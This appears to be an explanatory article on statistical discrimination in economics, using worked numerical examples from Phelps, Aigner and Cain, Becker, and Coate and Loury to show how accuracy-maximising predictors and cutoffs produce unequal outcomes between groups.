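# Why accuracy-maximizing systems can discriminate, and what that implies for specifying values

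## What does it mean for an accurate system to discriminate?

Statistical discrimination means treating people differently by group because group membership helps predict something the decision-maker cannot observe directly. Unlike prejudice, it does not require anyone involved to dislike anyone. Economists have modelled it since the early 1970s, mostly in hiring and pay. *Theories of Statistical Discrimination and Affirmative Action* (Fang and Moro, 2010) lists employers, college admissions officers, health care providers and police among those who may practise it. The same reasoning applies to software trained to make as few prediction errors as possible.

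Fang and Moro retell a standard example from labour-economics textbooks, in which an employer pays for job training that pays off only if the worker stays. Past experience suggests that young women leave more often than young men, perhaps because more of them go on to raise children, and the employer cannot tell in advance who will stay. Suppose that the training pays off after three years, and that the firm's records show, correctly, that 70 of every 100 young men stay that long and 45 of every 100 young women. If the firm knows only each worker's sex, it makes the fewest mistakes by training all the men and none of the women. This excludes the 45 women who would have stayed. They may be as skilled as the 70 men who stay, and they would have served the firm better than the 30 men who leave. This can happen even if the manager bears the women no ill will and the forecast is accurate for both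 groups.

### Predictors, errors and cutoffs

A predictor is a function that takes what someone knows about a case (the inputs, $X$) and returns a guess at what they do not know (the outcome, $Y$). In the training example, $X$ is the worker's sex, and $Y$ is 1 if the worker stays and 0 if the worker leaves. The builder fits the predictor to past cases in which both are on record, so $Y$ has to be something the firm measures, which may not be quite what it cares about. Prediction error is the gap between the guess and the outcome. For a yes-or-no outcome, the simplest measure of error is the share of guesses that are wrong.

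Hardt and Recht's textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) illustrates the rule with the fewest errors with the task of guessing the sex of an abalone, a sea snail, from the number of rings on its shell. The rule guesses whichever sex is more common among snails with that number of rings, which means male for up to eight rings and female for nine or more. It makes many mistakes, because rings carry little information about sex, but no other rule that uses only rings makes fewer. In hiring or lending, the firm usually sets a threshold on a predicted probability and selects everyone above it. If all mistakes count the same, a threshold of one half minimises them.

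Nothing in this procedure exempts group membership. Hansen, in *Econometrics*, proves two results that settle the matter for squared error (the gap between guess and outcome, squared and averaged over the population). The best prediction is the average outcome among people with the same inputs, $\mathbb{E}[Y\mid X]$, and adding an input never makes the best prediction worse. Writing $G$ for the group, one line shows why:

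$$\mathbb{E}\big[(Y-\mathbb{E}[Y\mid X])^2\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[(Y-\mathbb{E}[Y\mid X,G])^2\big]+\mathbb{E}\big[(\mathbb{E}[Y\mid X,G]-\mathbb{E}[Y\mid X])^2\big]$$

The left side of the equation is the error of the best predictor that ignores the group $G$, and the right side is the error of the best predictor that uses $G$ plus the average squared amount by which knowing $G$ changes the prediction. This added term is never negative, so ignoring $G$ can't reduce the error, and the two errors are equal only if knowing $G$ never changes the prediction.

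With equal numbers of men and women, a firm that ignored sex would predict a 0.575 chance of staying for everybody. Using sex changes the prediction to 0.70 for one group and 0.45 for the other. Each differs from 0.575 by 0.125, so the squared error falls by $0.125^2$, from about 0.244 to 0.229. The gain is small, but a builder who wants only accuracy has no reason to forgo it. This assumes the averages are known exactly; with little data, an extra input can make predictions less accurate. In Hansen's US wage data, the average pay of men and women differs by an estimated 24 percent, so a wage predictor that leaves out sex is less accurate unless its other inputs provide the same information.

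### Counting who gets what

Suppose the firm now has a better input, an interviewer's rating of each applicant as high or low. The rating is a signal, an observable but noisy indication of who will stay. Among both men and women, 80 percent of high-rated applicants stay, and 30 percent of low-rated applicants do. Interviewers give high ratings to 80 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women. The firm trains everyone whose predicted chance of staying is above one half, which means everyone with a high rating.

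| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Selected, stays | 64 | 24 |
| Selected, leaves | 16 | 6 |
| Turned away, would have stayed | 6 | 21 |
| Turned away, would have left | 14 | 49 |
| Total | 100 | 100 |

The base rate is the share of a group that has the outcome, still 70 percent for men and 45 percent for women. The selection rate is the share that gets the favourable decision, 80 percent for men and 30 percent for women. *Enhancing the Accuracy and Fairness of Human Decision Making* (2018) calls this "group benefit". Calibration means that people with the same score have the outcome at the same rate whichever group they belong to, and the ratings are calibrated by construction.

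The two error rates instead group the same people by what they would in fact have done. The false positive rate is the share of people who would leave whom the rule wrongly predicts will stay. It is 53 percent for men (16 of 30) and 11 percent for women (6 of 55). The false negative rate is the share of people who would stay whom the rule wrongly predicts will leave. It is 9 percent for men (6 of 70) and 47 percent for women (21 of 45).

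So a woman who would have stayed is about five times as likely to lose her place as a man who would have stayed, even though this time the firm has not used her sex. Once the firm knows the rating, knowing a person's sex changes no prediction, and the last term of the formula is zero. The rule is group-blind, meaning that it doesn't use group membership as an input. It is also much more accurate than the rule based on sex, with 49 mistakes in 200 cases instead of 75. The remaining mistakes fall unevenly because most of the women, including nearly half of those who would have stayed, have ratings below the cutoff.

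Accuracy alone doesn't determine whether the firm chose well. That also depends on a loss function, which specifies how bad each kind of mistake is. Suppose turning away a worker who would have stayed costs the firm three times as much as training one who leaves. The best cutoff then drops from one half to one quarter. The low-rated applicants, who have a 30 percent chance of staying, now clear it, so the firm accepts everyone. The two groups' selection rates rise from 80 and 30 percent to 100 percent each, even though the predictions stay the same.

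*Patterns, predictions, and actions* gives a more extreme example, a search for something present one time in a million, where a false alarm loses 100 and a real find gains 1,000,000. The right policy is to act once the chance of a real find reaches about one in ten thousand, even though nearly every action will be a false alarm, whereas a rule that minimised mistakes would almost never act.

It also matters whose costs the measure of utility includes. *Enhancing the Accuracy and Fairness of Human Decision Making* defines a decision rule's utility as the decision-maker's overall profit, a common choice. Under that definition, the loss to a woman who would have stayed counts only to the extent that the firm also loses.

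### Treatment, results and motive

People use the word "discrimination" for unequal treatment of similar individuals, for unequal results between groups, and for hostility. The training firm shows that one of these can occur without the others. When it had only sex to go on, it openly treated men and women differently. With the ratings, it applies one cutoff to everybody, and the results are still 80 percent against 30. Neither version involves hostility, and adding it would not change the table, because a manager who despised women but had to follow the ratings would select the same people.

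Unequal treatment is the hardest of these to define, because it depends on who counts as similar. In *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination*, Onuchic (2023) defines discrimination as different treatment of ostensibly equal people based solely on their observable identities, then points out that the definition requires specifying in what respect they are equal and whether anyone can observe it. In the table, men and women with the same rating are treated equally, but men and women who would have stayed are not.

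In *Statistical Theories of Discrimination in Labor Markets*, Aigner and Cain (1977) define economic discrimination as unequal pay for equal productivity, meaning workers' true productivity rather than their scores. They add that such discrimination between individuals is unavoidable, because any imperfect score underrates some people, within groups as well as between them, and those people are underpaid. If every college graduate gets one wage, equal to the average graduate's output, the best graduates are underpaid, but that does not wrong graduates as a group. Aigner and Cain therefore speak of group discrimination only where a group's average pay is out of proportion to its average productivity.

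Applying that test to training places instead of wages gives an awkward result, because women make up 39 percent of the people who would stay but get 27 percent of the places. If the firm had handed out something divisible, such as pay in proportion to each person's predicted chance of staying, the averages would have been 0.70 for men and 0.45 for women, matching the base rates. The disproportion comes from the cutoff, which turns differences in predicted chance into a yes or a no.

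Economists have never settled on a single definition of discrimination. In *Economic Discrimination against Women and Racial and Ethnic Minorities*, Cain (1984) defines it broadly in terms of gaps in economic well-being between groups, and more narrowly in terms of wage gaps between comparable workers. A gap in well-being between groups is weak evidence about whether comparable workers are paid differently. In their review *Race Discrimination* (2020), Lang and Spitzer find substantial evidence that discrimination exists but little knowledge of how much it contributes to observed disparities.

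Other fields classify discrimination differently. The National Academies' *Measuring Racial Discrimination* (2004) lists statistical profiling as a type of discrimination, alongside intentional discrimination, subtle discrimination, and practices embedded in an organisation's culture. The sociologists Mario Small and Devah Pager, whom Onuchic discusses, criticise economists for overlooking differential treatment that results from organisational rules or from people following the law, rather than from prejudice or statistical guesses.

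US law has two terms that roughly correspond to treatment and results. Disparate treatment means using group membership in a decision. Disparate impact occurs when a neutral practice burdens one group without sufficient justification. *The Bottom Line Concept in Equal Employment Opportunity Law* (Blumrosen, 1980) explains that after the Supreme Court decided *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* in 1971, a plaintiff could establish disparate impact without proving intent.

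### What prejudice costs, and what accuracy pays

Early economic theory explained discrimination by the employer's motive. In *The Economics of Discrimination* (1957), Gary Becker treated prejudice as a taste that an employer will pay to satisfy, like a taste for a pleasant office. Taste-based discrimination is treating people worse because one dislikes their group, even when doing so leaves one worse off. Becker measured the taste by a "discrimination coefficient". In the version given in lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare, an employer with coefficient $d$ behaves as if a Black worker's wage $w_B$ were $w_B(1+d)$, and so hires Black workers only if $d$ is no larger than the proportional wage gap, $(w_W-w_B)/w_B$.

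Say that equally productive white and Black workers earn $20 and $16 an hour, so white workers earn 25 percent more. An employer with a coefficient of 0.3 hires only white workers and loses $4 of profit on each hour of labour it could have hired for $16. A rival without this prejudice hires at $16, earns more and can afford to buy the prejudiced firm out, so in the long run only the least prejudiced firms should survive. If enough such rivals enter the market, as Chicago Booth's *How Gary Becker saw the scourge of discrimination* recounts, their demand for the cheaper workers could close the wage gap.

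According to Onuchic, the main objection is Kenneth Arrow's, that this wrongly implies wage gaps due to prejudiced employers should be temporary. One reply is that looking for work takes time. If some employers refuse to hire Black workers, those workers expect less from further search and accept lower offers, so even unprejudiced firms have a reason to offer them less.

Becker (1992) qualified the simple version of his theory in his Nobel lecture, *The Economic Way of Looking at Life*. He argued that whether prejudiced employers survive competition depends on how tastes vary among employers and on the technology of production, and he thought fellow employees and customers were far more important sources of discrimination. Competition does much less to eliminate discrimination from these sources. If customers avoid a Black car salesman, he sells fewer cars, so even an unprejudiced employer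 who predicts his sales correctly has a financial reason to pass him over. An accurate predictor of sales will reproduce the customers' dislike because that dislike affects sales.

Edmund Phelps in 1972 and Arrow in 1973 removed dislike from the model. Their employers care only about productivity, which they cannot fully observe. Phelps showed how correct beliefs about groups lead such an employer to treat people with the same test score differently. Arrow showed how employers' beliefs can create the group differences they describe. Economists often cite the two papers together, but Fang and Moro stress that they trace inequality to different sources, since Phelps starts from a difference between the groups and Arrow derives one between groups that began alike.

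Both papers assume that the employer's beliefs are correct. Aigner and Cain insist on this against economists who had read the theory as one of employer error. An employer who wrongly thinks one group is less productive overpays the other, and should lose money to competitors much as Becker's prejudiced employer does. But when the group difference is real and the employer's other information is imperfect, an employer who ignores group membership predicts less accurately and loses money, so competition favours unequal treatment.

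## How can correct predictions treat equally able people differently?

*The Statistical Theory of Racism and Sexism* (Phelps, 1972) begins with a traveller in a strange town who must choose between dinner at the hotel and dinner elsewhere. The traveller knows nothing about the individual restaurants, believes the hotel's is worse at least half the time, and would find it hard to learn more. So the traveller always eats elsewhere. The hotel would sometimes have served the better dinner, but no other rule has a better expected result. An employer is in the same position if it believes that one group of applicants is less qualified on average and if information about individuals is expensive.

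Employers usually know something about the individual, though, such as a test score. Most of Phelps's paper is about how to combine that score with what the employer knows about the group.

### Combining a score with a group average

Let $q$ be an applicant's true skill. The employer sees only a score $s$, which is skill plus noise:

$$s=q+e$$

The noise $e$ averages zero and is independent of skill. Within the applicant's group, skill has mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$ (the average squared distance from the mean), and the noise has variance $\tau^2$.

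The employer could ignore the score and guess $\mu$ for everybody, or it could take the score at face value and guess $s$. Between these, it can start at the group mean and move some fraction $\gamma$ of the way towards the score:

$$\hat q=\mu+\gamma(s-\mu)$$

Putting $q+e$ in place of $s$ shows how far this guess misses:

$$q-\hat q=(1-\gamma)(q-\mu)-\gamma e$$

The first part is the error from treating people as closer to average than they are. The second part is luck that the employer has mistaken for skill. Because skill and noise are unrelated, the average squared error is just the sum of two terms:

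$$(1-\gamma)^2\sigma^2+\gamma^2\tau^2$$

A larger $\gamma$ shrinks the first term and inflates the second. The sum is smallest where its derivative is zero, that is, where $(1-\gamma)\sigma^2=\gamma\tau^2$, which gives

$$\gamma=\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+\tau^2},\qquad \hat q=\gamma s+(1-\gamma)\mu$$

So the best guess is a weighted average of the person's own score and the group's mean. With a perfect test, $\tau^2$ is zero and $\gamma$ is one, so the group mean gets no weight. The noisier the test, the more weight the group mean gets. If skill and noise both follow normal distributions (bell curves), no other way of using the score predicts skill better, because this weighted average is then exactly $\mathbb{E}[q\mid s]$, the average skill of people in that group with that score.

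Marking down a high score is correct on average, though it may look ungenerous. Suppose mean skill is 50 and both variances are 100, so that $\gamma$ is one half. An applicant who scores 70 gets a prediction of 60. That applicant might have a skill of 60 and 10 points of good luck, or a skill of 80 and 10 points of bad luck. Good and bad luck of that size are equally common, but about 55 times as many people have a skill of 60 as have a skill of 80.

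### A lower mean or a wider spread

Phelps's first case is a difference in group means. Suppose applicants from the north average 50 and applicants from the south average 45, with both variances still 100. A northerner who scores 70 gets a prediction of 60, and a southerner with the same score gets 57.5. The southerner would need to score 75 to get a prediction of 60. The gap in predictions is $(1-\gamma)$ times the gap in means, so it depends on both the group means and the quality of the test. It would grow to 3.75 points if the noise variance were 300, and vanish if the test were perfect.

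People with the same skill get different predictions too. Northerners whose true skill is 60 get an average prediction of 55, and equally skilled southerners get 52.5. Aigner and Cain argue that paying people according to these predictions is not economic discrimination, because each group's average pay matches its average productivity. They argue that an employer who paid everyone with the same score the same amount would be discriminating against the more productive group. They blame earlier discrimination in schooling and other preparation for work. They still call the unequal pay of equally able people "profoundly disturbing", but take some comfort that employers learn more about their workers over time.

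In Phelps's second case, the employer believes that skill varies more among Black applicants than among white ones. A larger $\sigma^2$ raises $\gamma$, so a high score raises the employer's prediction more for a Black applicant than for a white one. Suppose both groups average 50, the noise variance is 100, and the skill variances are 300 and 100. A score of 70 then leads to a prediction of 65 in the more varied group and 60 in the other, while a score of 30 leads to predictions of 35 and 40, respectively.

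Phelps also briefly mentions a case in which Black applicants' scores are noisier, which has the opposite effect. Aigner and Cain considered this case more realistic. They cited research in which the Scholastic Aptitude Test predicted college grades less reliably for Black students than for white students, and they saw no reason to assume that the spread of true ability differed between the groups. The later models of unequal pay in this tradition that Fang and Moro survey build on the case of noisier scores.

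### Two groups with the same skills

Suppose two equally large groups of applicants, A and B, both have normally distributed skill with mean 50 and standard deviation 10 (variance 100). The groups differ only in the test's noise, which has variance 100 for A and 300 for B. An organisation that knows all this selects everyone whose predicted skill is above 60.

For group A, $\gamma=100/(100+100)=0.5$, and for group B, $\gamma=100/(100+300)=0.25$. The predictions are therefore

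$$\hat q_A=0.5\,s+25,\qquad \hat q_B=0.25\,s+37.5$$

Setting each equal to 60 gives the score an applicant needs, which is 70 in group A and 90 in group B.

The variance of scores is the variance of skill plus the variance of noise. In group A it is 200, so the standard deviation is 14.1 and a score of 70 is 1.41 standard deviations above the mean. In group B it is 400, so the standard deviation is 20 and a score of 90 is 2 standard deviations above the mean. If scores are normally distributed, 7.9 percent of group A score above 70 and 2.3 percent of group B score above 90. In both groups, 15.9 percent of people have a true skill above 60, which is one standard deviation above the mean.

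The average skill of the people selected equals their average prediction, since the predictions are right on average. Predictions have a standard deviation of $0.5\times14.1=7.07$ in group A and $0.25\times20=5$ in group B. The mean of the upper tail of a normal distribution is its overall mean plus its standard deviation times $\varphi(z)/P$, where $z$ is the cutoff in standard deviations, $\varphi(z)$ the height of the bell curve there and $P$ the share of people beyond it:

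$$50+7.07\times\frac{0.1468}{0.0786}\approx63.2,\qquad 50+5\times\frac{0.0540}{0.02275}\approx61.9$$

Weighted by the number of people from each group, the average is about 62.9.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean skill | 50 | 50 |
| Weight on the person's own score | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Score needed | 70 | 90 |
| Selection rate | 7.9% | 2.3% |
| Share with true skill above 60 | 15.9% | 15.9% |
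| Of those above 60, share selected | 33% | 8% |
| Mean skill of those selected | 63.2 | 61.9 |

This rule maximizes accuracy. Given a score, true skill is spread symmetrically around the prediction, so a prediction above 60 means a better than even chance that true skill is above 60. Any other rule that uses only scores and groups would make more mistakes about who exceeds 60, and would earn less for an organisation that gains $q-60$ from each person it takes on.

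Equally able people can have very different chances of selection. An applicant with a true skill of 70, better than about 98 percent of either group, has a 50 percent chance in group A, where average luck is enough. In group B, the same person needs 20 points of good luck and has a 12 percent chance. The organisation can't correct this case by case, because it can't tell which people in B with a score of 80 have a true skill of 70.

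The organisation used the same cutoff in predicted skill for both groups, which meant that members of B needed a score 20 points higher. Those selected from B are still slightly less skilled on average than those selected from A, because A has more people with predictions far above the cutoff. Someone who looked only at the people selected might wrongly conclude that the organisation had held B to a lower standard.

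### Is this economic discrimination?

Suppose the organisation instead hires everybody and pays each person their predicted skill. Someone who scores 70 earns 60 in group A and 55 in group B, while someone who scores 30 earns 40 in A and 45 in B. Belonging to B therefore lowers pay for high scorers and raises it for low scorers. The noise averages out within each group, so average predicted skill equals average actual skill, and both groups earn 50 on average.

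Phelps counted different pay for the same score as discrimination. Aigner and Cain objected that a score matters to an employer only as a guide to productivity. Every worker here earns what the employer can expect them to produce, and equally able groups earn the same on average. A law requiring equal pay for equal scores would move money from B's low scorers to its high scorers without making the group better off overall.

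The objection is correct for this pay scheme, but not for every scheme. As Onuchic explains, two equally able groups must have equal average pay whenever pay rises in a straight line with predicted skill. But if pay rises faster at the top, the group with clearer signals earns more on average, because its predictions are more spread out and reach the top more often.

Aigner and Cain got a gap in average pay by giving the employer a dislike of risk. They gave it a utility of $a-be^{-cq}$, with $b$ and $c$ positive, so that each extra unit of skill is worth less than the one before. With normal distributions, the employer then ranks workers by

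$$\mathbb{E}[q\mid s]-k\,\mathrm{Var}(q\mid s),\qquad k=c/2$$

The variance in this expression is the uncertainty that remains after the employer sees the score. It equals $\sigma^2(1-\gamma)$, which is 50 for group A and 75 for group B. If $k$ is 0.1, the employer deducts 5 points from the pay of every worker in A and 7.5 from the pay of every worker in B. Average pay falls to 45 in A and 42.5 in B, although average skill is 50 in both groups, so there is now economic discrimination by Aigner and Cain's own definition. They acknowledge that the gap would not count as discrimination if being "easy to assess" were considered part of a worker's ability, but they prefer to call it discrimination.

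Aigner and Cain doubted that risk explained much of the real wage gap. Black workers at the time earned perhaps 10 to 30 percent less than white workers with the same schooling, a gap that seemed too large to be a risk discount. A large firm can spread the risk over many workers, and the employers who mind risk least should bid up the wages of group B. A large discount would also give someone a reason to develop a better test. The model also implies that the lowest scorers in B (those below 40, with the numbers above) earn more than workers in A with the same scores, and Aigner and Cain knew of no data that showed this.

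Aigner and Cain's other model does not assume that employers dislike risk. Like the two-group example, it has a cutoff, but it is more extreme. The test is perfect for white applicants and worthless for Black applicants, and the employer hires only people predicted to be above average. The employer hires half the white applicants but no Black applicants, because every Black applicant is predicted to be exactly average. Aigner and Cain thought this model fitted college admissions better than the labour market.

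*A Statistical Theory of Discrimination in Labor Markets*, an earlier draft by Aigner and Cain (1974), distinguishes two criteria. The first is whether an employer pays or hires people according to their expected productivity. The second, which they call the group test, compares each group's pay with its productivity. An employer that uses a cutoff meets the first criterion but fails the second. In the two-group example, group B contains half of all the people above 60 but gets 22 percent of the places. As with the training places, the cutoff creates the disproportion, so Aigner and Cain's objection has much less force for yes-or-no decisions than for wages.

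The pay schemes that avoid the problem are also rather special cases. Onuchic describes work by Christopher Chambers and Federico Echenique (2021) in which firms match workers to different tasks and pay them for what they produce. If two groups have the same skills but send different signals, some possible firm would pay them differently on average. This can happen even when neither group's signals are more informative overall.

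### When places are scarce

Cornell and Welch (1996), in *Culture, Information, and Screening Discrimination*, studied an employer that has no preference for its own group and knows that the groups are equally good. It can judge applicants from its own background more accurately than other applicants. It hires the best prospect from a large pool, so the person it hires will probably share its background.

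In the mechanism Fang and Moro describe, applicants from the employer's own group send it more signals, all drawn from the same distribution. The extra signals let the employer judge more confidently whether an applicant is good or bad, so its predictions for that group spread further from the mean. Cornell and Welch proved that this holds for any distribution of signals. As the number of applicants per place grows, the probability that the employer's own group fills every place approaches one.

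In the two-group example, if the applicants and the test stay the same and only the number of places changes, the organisation moves its cutoff up or down until the places are full.

| Places per 1,000 applicants | Cutoff (predicted skill) | A's share of places | B's share of places |
|---|---|---|---|
| 801 | 45 | 47% | 53% |
| 500 | 50 | 50% | 50% |
| 199 | 55 | 60% | 40% |
| 51 | 60 | 78% | 22% |
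| 9 | 65 | 93% | 7% |
| 1 | 70 | 99% | 1% |

If there are places for half the applicants, the noise doesn't change how many people from each group get in. When most people get a place, B does slightly better than A, because the organisation has trouble identifying the weakest people in B and lets more of them through. A noisy signal therefore hurts a group when few applicants are accepted, as with senior posts or selective colleges, and can help it when most are accepted.

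Fain (2016), in *Screening Discrimination in a Broader Context*, points out that Cornell and Welch's main model has a single majority-run firm that always gets the applicant it wants. In reality, that applicant may take a better offer elsewhere, and minority-run firms may be better at judging minority applicants. Employers can also assess some qualifications, such as years of education, equally well for everyone. Fain simulated a labour market with these features, in which majority-run and minority-run firms compete by posting wages. The result was segregated firms, with little effect on minority workers' median wages or their chances of a job.

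That is good evidence that Cornell and Welch's mechanism alone does not produce a large wage gap across a whole economy. But Fain's minority workers do well because some employers can assess them accurately. The result is less reassuring if every employer buys the same test and that test is noisier for B, because the people in B whom one employer overlooks would look no better to the next.

### What the model leaves unexplained

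All these results treat the group means and the noise as fixed and known to the employer. If the employer is wrong about them, its predictions are no longer the best available. The models also hold skill fixed, although people who expect employers to discount their scores have less reason to acquire skills.

A test can also be biased, for example by scoring everyone in B 10 points too low. An employer who knows this can add the points back and predict as well as they could without the bias, so Aigner and Cain treat such a bias as harmless. The employer can't correct for noise this way, because they don't know whose score was too low and whose was too high.

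There is good evidence that people use group statistics in this way. *Racial Discrimination in the Labor Market* (Lang and Lehmann, 2012) describes experiments that the economist John List ran with dealers at a sports-card show. The dealers' opening prices were about 30 percent higher for women, non-white buyers and older buyers than for young white men. But when asked to share out $5, the same dealers gave these groups no less. When the dealers knew that the experimenter had set each buyer's maximum price at random, they no longer treated the groups differently. Most dealers could also match the groups to the actual distributions of what buyers would pay, and experienced dealers did this best.

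The evidence on whether employers find Black workers harder to assess is mixed. Most of the studies that Lang and Lehmann review use scores on the Armed Forces Qualifying Test as a proxy for ability. Researchers can see these scores, but employers usually cannot. If employers at first know less about Black workers' ability, Black workers' pay should track their scores more closely as they gain experience. Joshua Pinkston found this pattern for Black men but not for white men. Peter Arcidiacono and colleagues, however, found no difference between Black and white workers in how much employers know about their ability at first or how quickly employers learn about it.

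Noisier scores alone also have trouble explaining how the wage gap varies among workers. If they were the only cause, able Black workers would lose most, because they have the most to gain from an employer who believes their scores. Aigner and Cain thought the data of the 1970s fit this prediction, since the gap widened with schooling and experience. But in the later studies of men that Lang and Lehmann review, the gap is smallest among the highly educated and may disappear for them. The noise model could still fit if employers can judge graduates of both groups well and have trouble mainly with less educated Black workers. Some evidence supports this, since high test scores go with higher earnings among white high-school dropouts but not among Black ones.

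The model also doesn't explain why groups A and B differ, and they could be any two groups. Phelps suggested that an employer's belief in a lower mean might come from its own experience of the two groups, or from a general view that Black people and women grow up disadvantaged by other people's hostility and prejudice. He noted that in the second case the discrimination perpetuates itself. He did not claim to know how much real discrimination is statistical, and he wrote that it is "no less damaging to its victims for being statistical". Onuchic adds that economic theory does little to explain which groups people end up treating differently.

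Noise is easy to mistake for a trait of the people assessed. The variance of 300 in the example describes how a particular test performs on members of group B. Many writers attribute such noise to differences in language and manner between applicants and interviewers, which make an able candidate hard to recognise. Aigner and Cain compare the situation to that of foreign workers, whom employers had already begun to test in the workers' own language.

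## How can a belief about a group make itself true?

People work to acquire many skills because they expect employers to reward them. Phelps's model leaves this out, since it assumes that people's skills do not depend on what employers think of them. If employers expect little of a group and reward its members less, fewer of them will make the effort to acquire those skills, and the employers' low expectations will become accurate.

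Kenneth Arrow put this idea into a model in 1973. In the version that Fang and Moro give, only workers who have paid for training can do a firm's skilled jobs, and the firm cannot see who has trained. It spends $r$ on testing each worker it tries out, and pays the skilled wage $w$ only to those who pass. If a share $\pi$ of a group has trained, the firm tests $1/\pi$ workers for each skilled one it finds. Competition removes any profit, so a skilled worker's output $f$ just covers the wage and the testing:

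$$w=f-\frac{r}{\pi}$$

Suppose a skilled worker's output is worth $100, a test costs $20 and the unskilled job pays $30. If 80 percent of a group has trained, its skilled workers earn $75, so training raises a worker's pay by $45. If only 40 percent has trained, they earn $50, so training raises pay by $20. Suppose also that in every group, 80 percent of people can train for less than $45 and 40 percent for less than $20. Then either training rate sustains itself. Two groups with identical training costs can earn different wages in the same job, even when employers correctly judge how many people in each group have trained.

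Fang and Moro point out a gap in Arrow's model. An untrained worker who tries the skilled job ends up with nothing, so none should apply, and the firm would have no reason to test anyone. Lang and Lehmann explain that early models of this kind fell out of favour for another reason. In those models, workers invested in things like education, and employers could keep a low opinion of Black workers only if no Black workers invested, but some did. Later models therefore assume that employers see a worker's investment imperfectly.

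### When noise discourages training

Shelly Lundberg and Richard Startz (1983) kept Phelps's noisy score but let workers raise their own skill. A worker with natural ability $a$ who does an amount $X$ of training has skill $q=a+bX$ and bears a cost of $cX^2/2$. The employer pays predicted skill, giving weight $\gamma$ to the worker's own score and the rest to the group mean. One more unit of training raises the worker's score by $b$ but raises pay by only $\gamma b$, because no single worker can move the group mean. Workers stop training when the cost of another unit, $cX$, reaches that gain:

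$$X^*=\gamma\,\frac{b}{c}$$

In the previous section, groups A and B had equal skills, but their weights were 0.5 and 0.25. If $b$ is 1 and $c$ is 0.1, members of A do 5 units of training and members of B do 2.5. Average skill rises from 50 to 55 in A and to 52.5 in B, so the difference in test quality has created a difference in skill. Each group's average pay still equals its average productivity, so this is not economic discrimination under Aigner and Cain's definition.

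This applies to training that employers can't see. Lang and Lehmann describe work by Kevin Lang and Michael Manove on training that employers can see, such as years of schooling. There the incentive is reversed, because someone whose ability is hard to judge has more reason to get a visible credential. Black workers do get more education than white workers with similar scores on the Armed Forces Qualifying Test.

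### The same costs and the same test

Lundberg and Startz assume that the test is noisier for one group. *Will Affirmative-Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes?* (Coate and Loury, 1993) drops that assumption. In its model, both groups have the same training costs and take the same test, and only employers' beliefs about them can differ.

Each worker knows what training would cost them and decides whether to train before meeting an employer. The employer then sees the worker's group and test score, but not whether the worker has trained, and decides whether to promote them to a better job. Pay depends only on the job, and the better job is worth an extra $\omega$ to any worker. The employer gains from promoting a trained worker and loses from promoting an untrained one.

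Let $\pi$ be the share of the group that the employer believes has trained, and let $f_q(\theta)$ and $f_u(\theta)$ be how often trained and untrained workers get a score of $\theta$. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a worker with that score has trained is

$$\frac{\pi f_q(\theta)}{\pi f_q(\theta)+(1-\pi)f_u(\theta)}$$

Higher scores are relatively more common among trained workers, so the employer promotes everyone above some cutoff $s$. It sets a lower cutoff when it has a better opinion of the group.

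Workers respond to the cutoff. If $F_q(s)$ and $F_u(s)$ are the shares of trained and untrained workers who score below it, training raises the chance of promotion by $F_u(s)-F_q(s)$. A worker trains if it costs no more than $\omega$ times that amount. Writing $G(c)$ for the share of workers whose cost is at most $c$, a belief confirms itself when

$$\pi=G\Big(\omega\,\big[F_u(s(\pi))-F_q(s(\pi))\big]\Big)$$

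Coate and Loury draw this as two curves, with the cutoff on the horizontal axis and the trained share on the vertical. The employers' curve slopes downwards. The workers' curve is a hump, because training makes no difference if the cutoff is so low that everyone gets the job or so high that nobody does. Wherever the curves cross, employers' belief about the trained share leads them to set a cutoff at which that share of workers trains. If the hump rises above the employers' curve anywhere, the curves cross at least twice, and employers can apply the cutoff from one crossing to one group and the cutoff from another crossing to the other group.

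Some crossings are unstable, meaning that a small error in employers' beliefs leads to a larger one in the next round. Coate and Loury expect lasting discrimination only at stable crossings, where small errors correct themselves.

### A high and a low equilibrium

Coate and Loury illustrate the model with a test that has three results: pass, unclear and fail. Suppose 20 percent of trained workers pass and the rest get an unclear result, while half of untrained workers get an unclear result and half fail. The better job is worth an extra $15,000, and workers' training costs are spread evenly between zero and $10,000. Employers want to make as few mistakes as possible, so they promote anyone who is more likely than not to have trained.

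They promote everyone who passes and nobody who fails. Their decision about an unclear result depends on the worker's group. If more than 38.5 percent of the whole group has trained, then more than half of its workers with unclear results have trained.

Suppose employers promote workers from group A who have unclear results. Every trained worker in A gets the better job, and so do half of the untrained workers. Training therefore adds 50 percentage points to the chance of promotion, which is worth $7,500, and 75 percent of workers in A train. If employers turn away workers from group B with unclear results, a trained worker has a 20 percent chance of promotion and an untrained worker has none. Training is then worth only $3,000, and 30 percent of workers in B train. An employer who wants to avoid mistakes is right to use each policy for its group.

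| Per 1,000 workers | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | 750 | 300 |
| Unclear results | 725 | 590 |
| Share of unclear results from trained workers | 83% | 41% |
| Promoted | 875 | 60 |
| Untrained but promoted | 125 | 0 |
| Trained but turned away | 0 | 240 |

An auditor who checked the employers' forecasts against the facts would find them correct for both groups. Changing the decision on unclear results would lead to more mistakes in either group. The auditor could learn that B has less training, but not that the cutoff is the cause. If employers had started with the opposite beliefs, the two columns would be swapped and the forecasts would be just as accurate.

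Checking whether the people who got the job are qualified may not reveal the problem either. In a similar example by Lang and Lehmann, 56 percent of a group is qualified in the high equilibrium and 44 percent in the low one, but 79.5 percent of the people in the harder job are qualified in both.

Coate and Loury point out that it is a mistake to attribute such a gap to the group's inherent limits, but that an employer who understands the mechanism still can't fix it alone. Workers train before they know which employer they will meet, so if one employer started promoting members of B with unclear results, it would make more mistakes and change almost nobody's decision to train.

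In this model, moving B to the high equilibrium would help B's workers and their employers without harming A, because the groups don't affect each other. Fang and Moro describe a model by Andrea Moro and Peter Norman in which firms need both skilled and routine labour, and wages adjust to supply. As a result, more training in one group lowers the reward for training in the other. Group A then benefits from B's low level of training, and B can't escape it just by changing its own expectations.

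### What a hiring quota does

The simplest remedy would be to require one cutoff for both groups, which would give them the same reason to train. Coate and Loury assume that a regulator can't enforce this, because it sees whom an employer promoted but not the test results. Zhu (2024), in *Interventions Against Machine-Assisted Statistical Discrimination*, argues that when a machine-learning system produces the beliefs, outsiders can verify them, so a regulator can base rules on them. Such rules can work where affirmative action does not, even if the beliefs are wrong.

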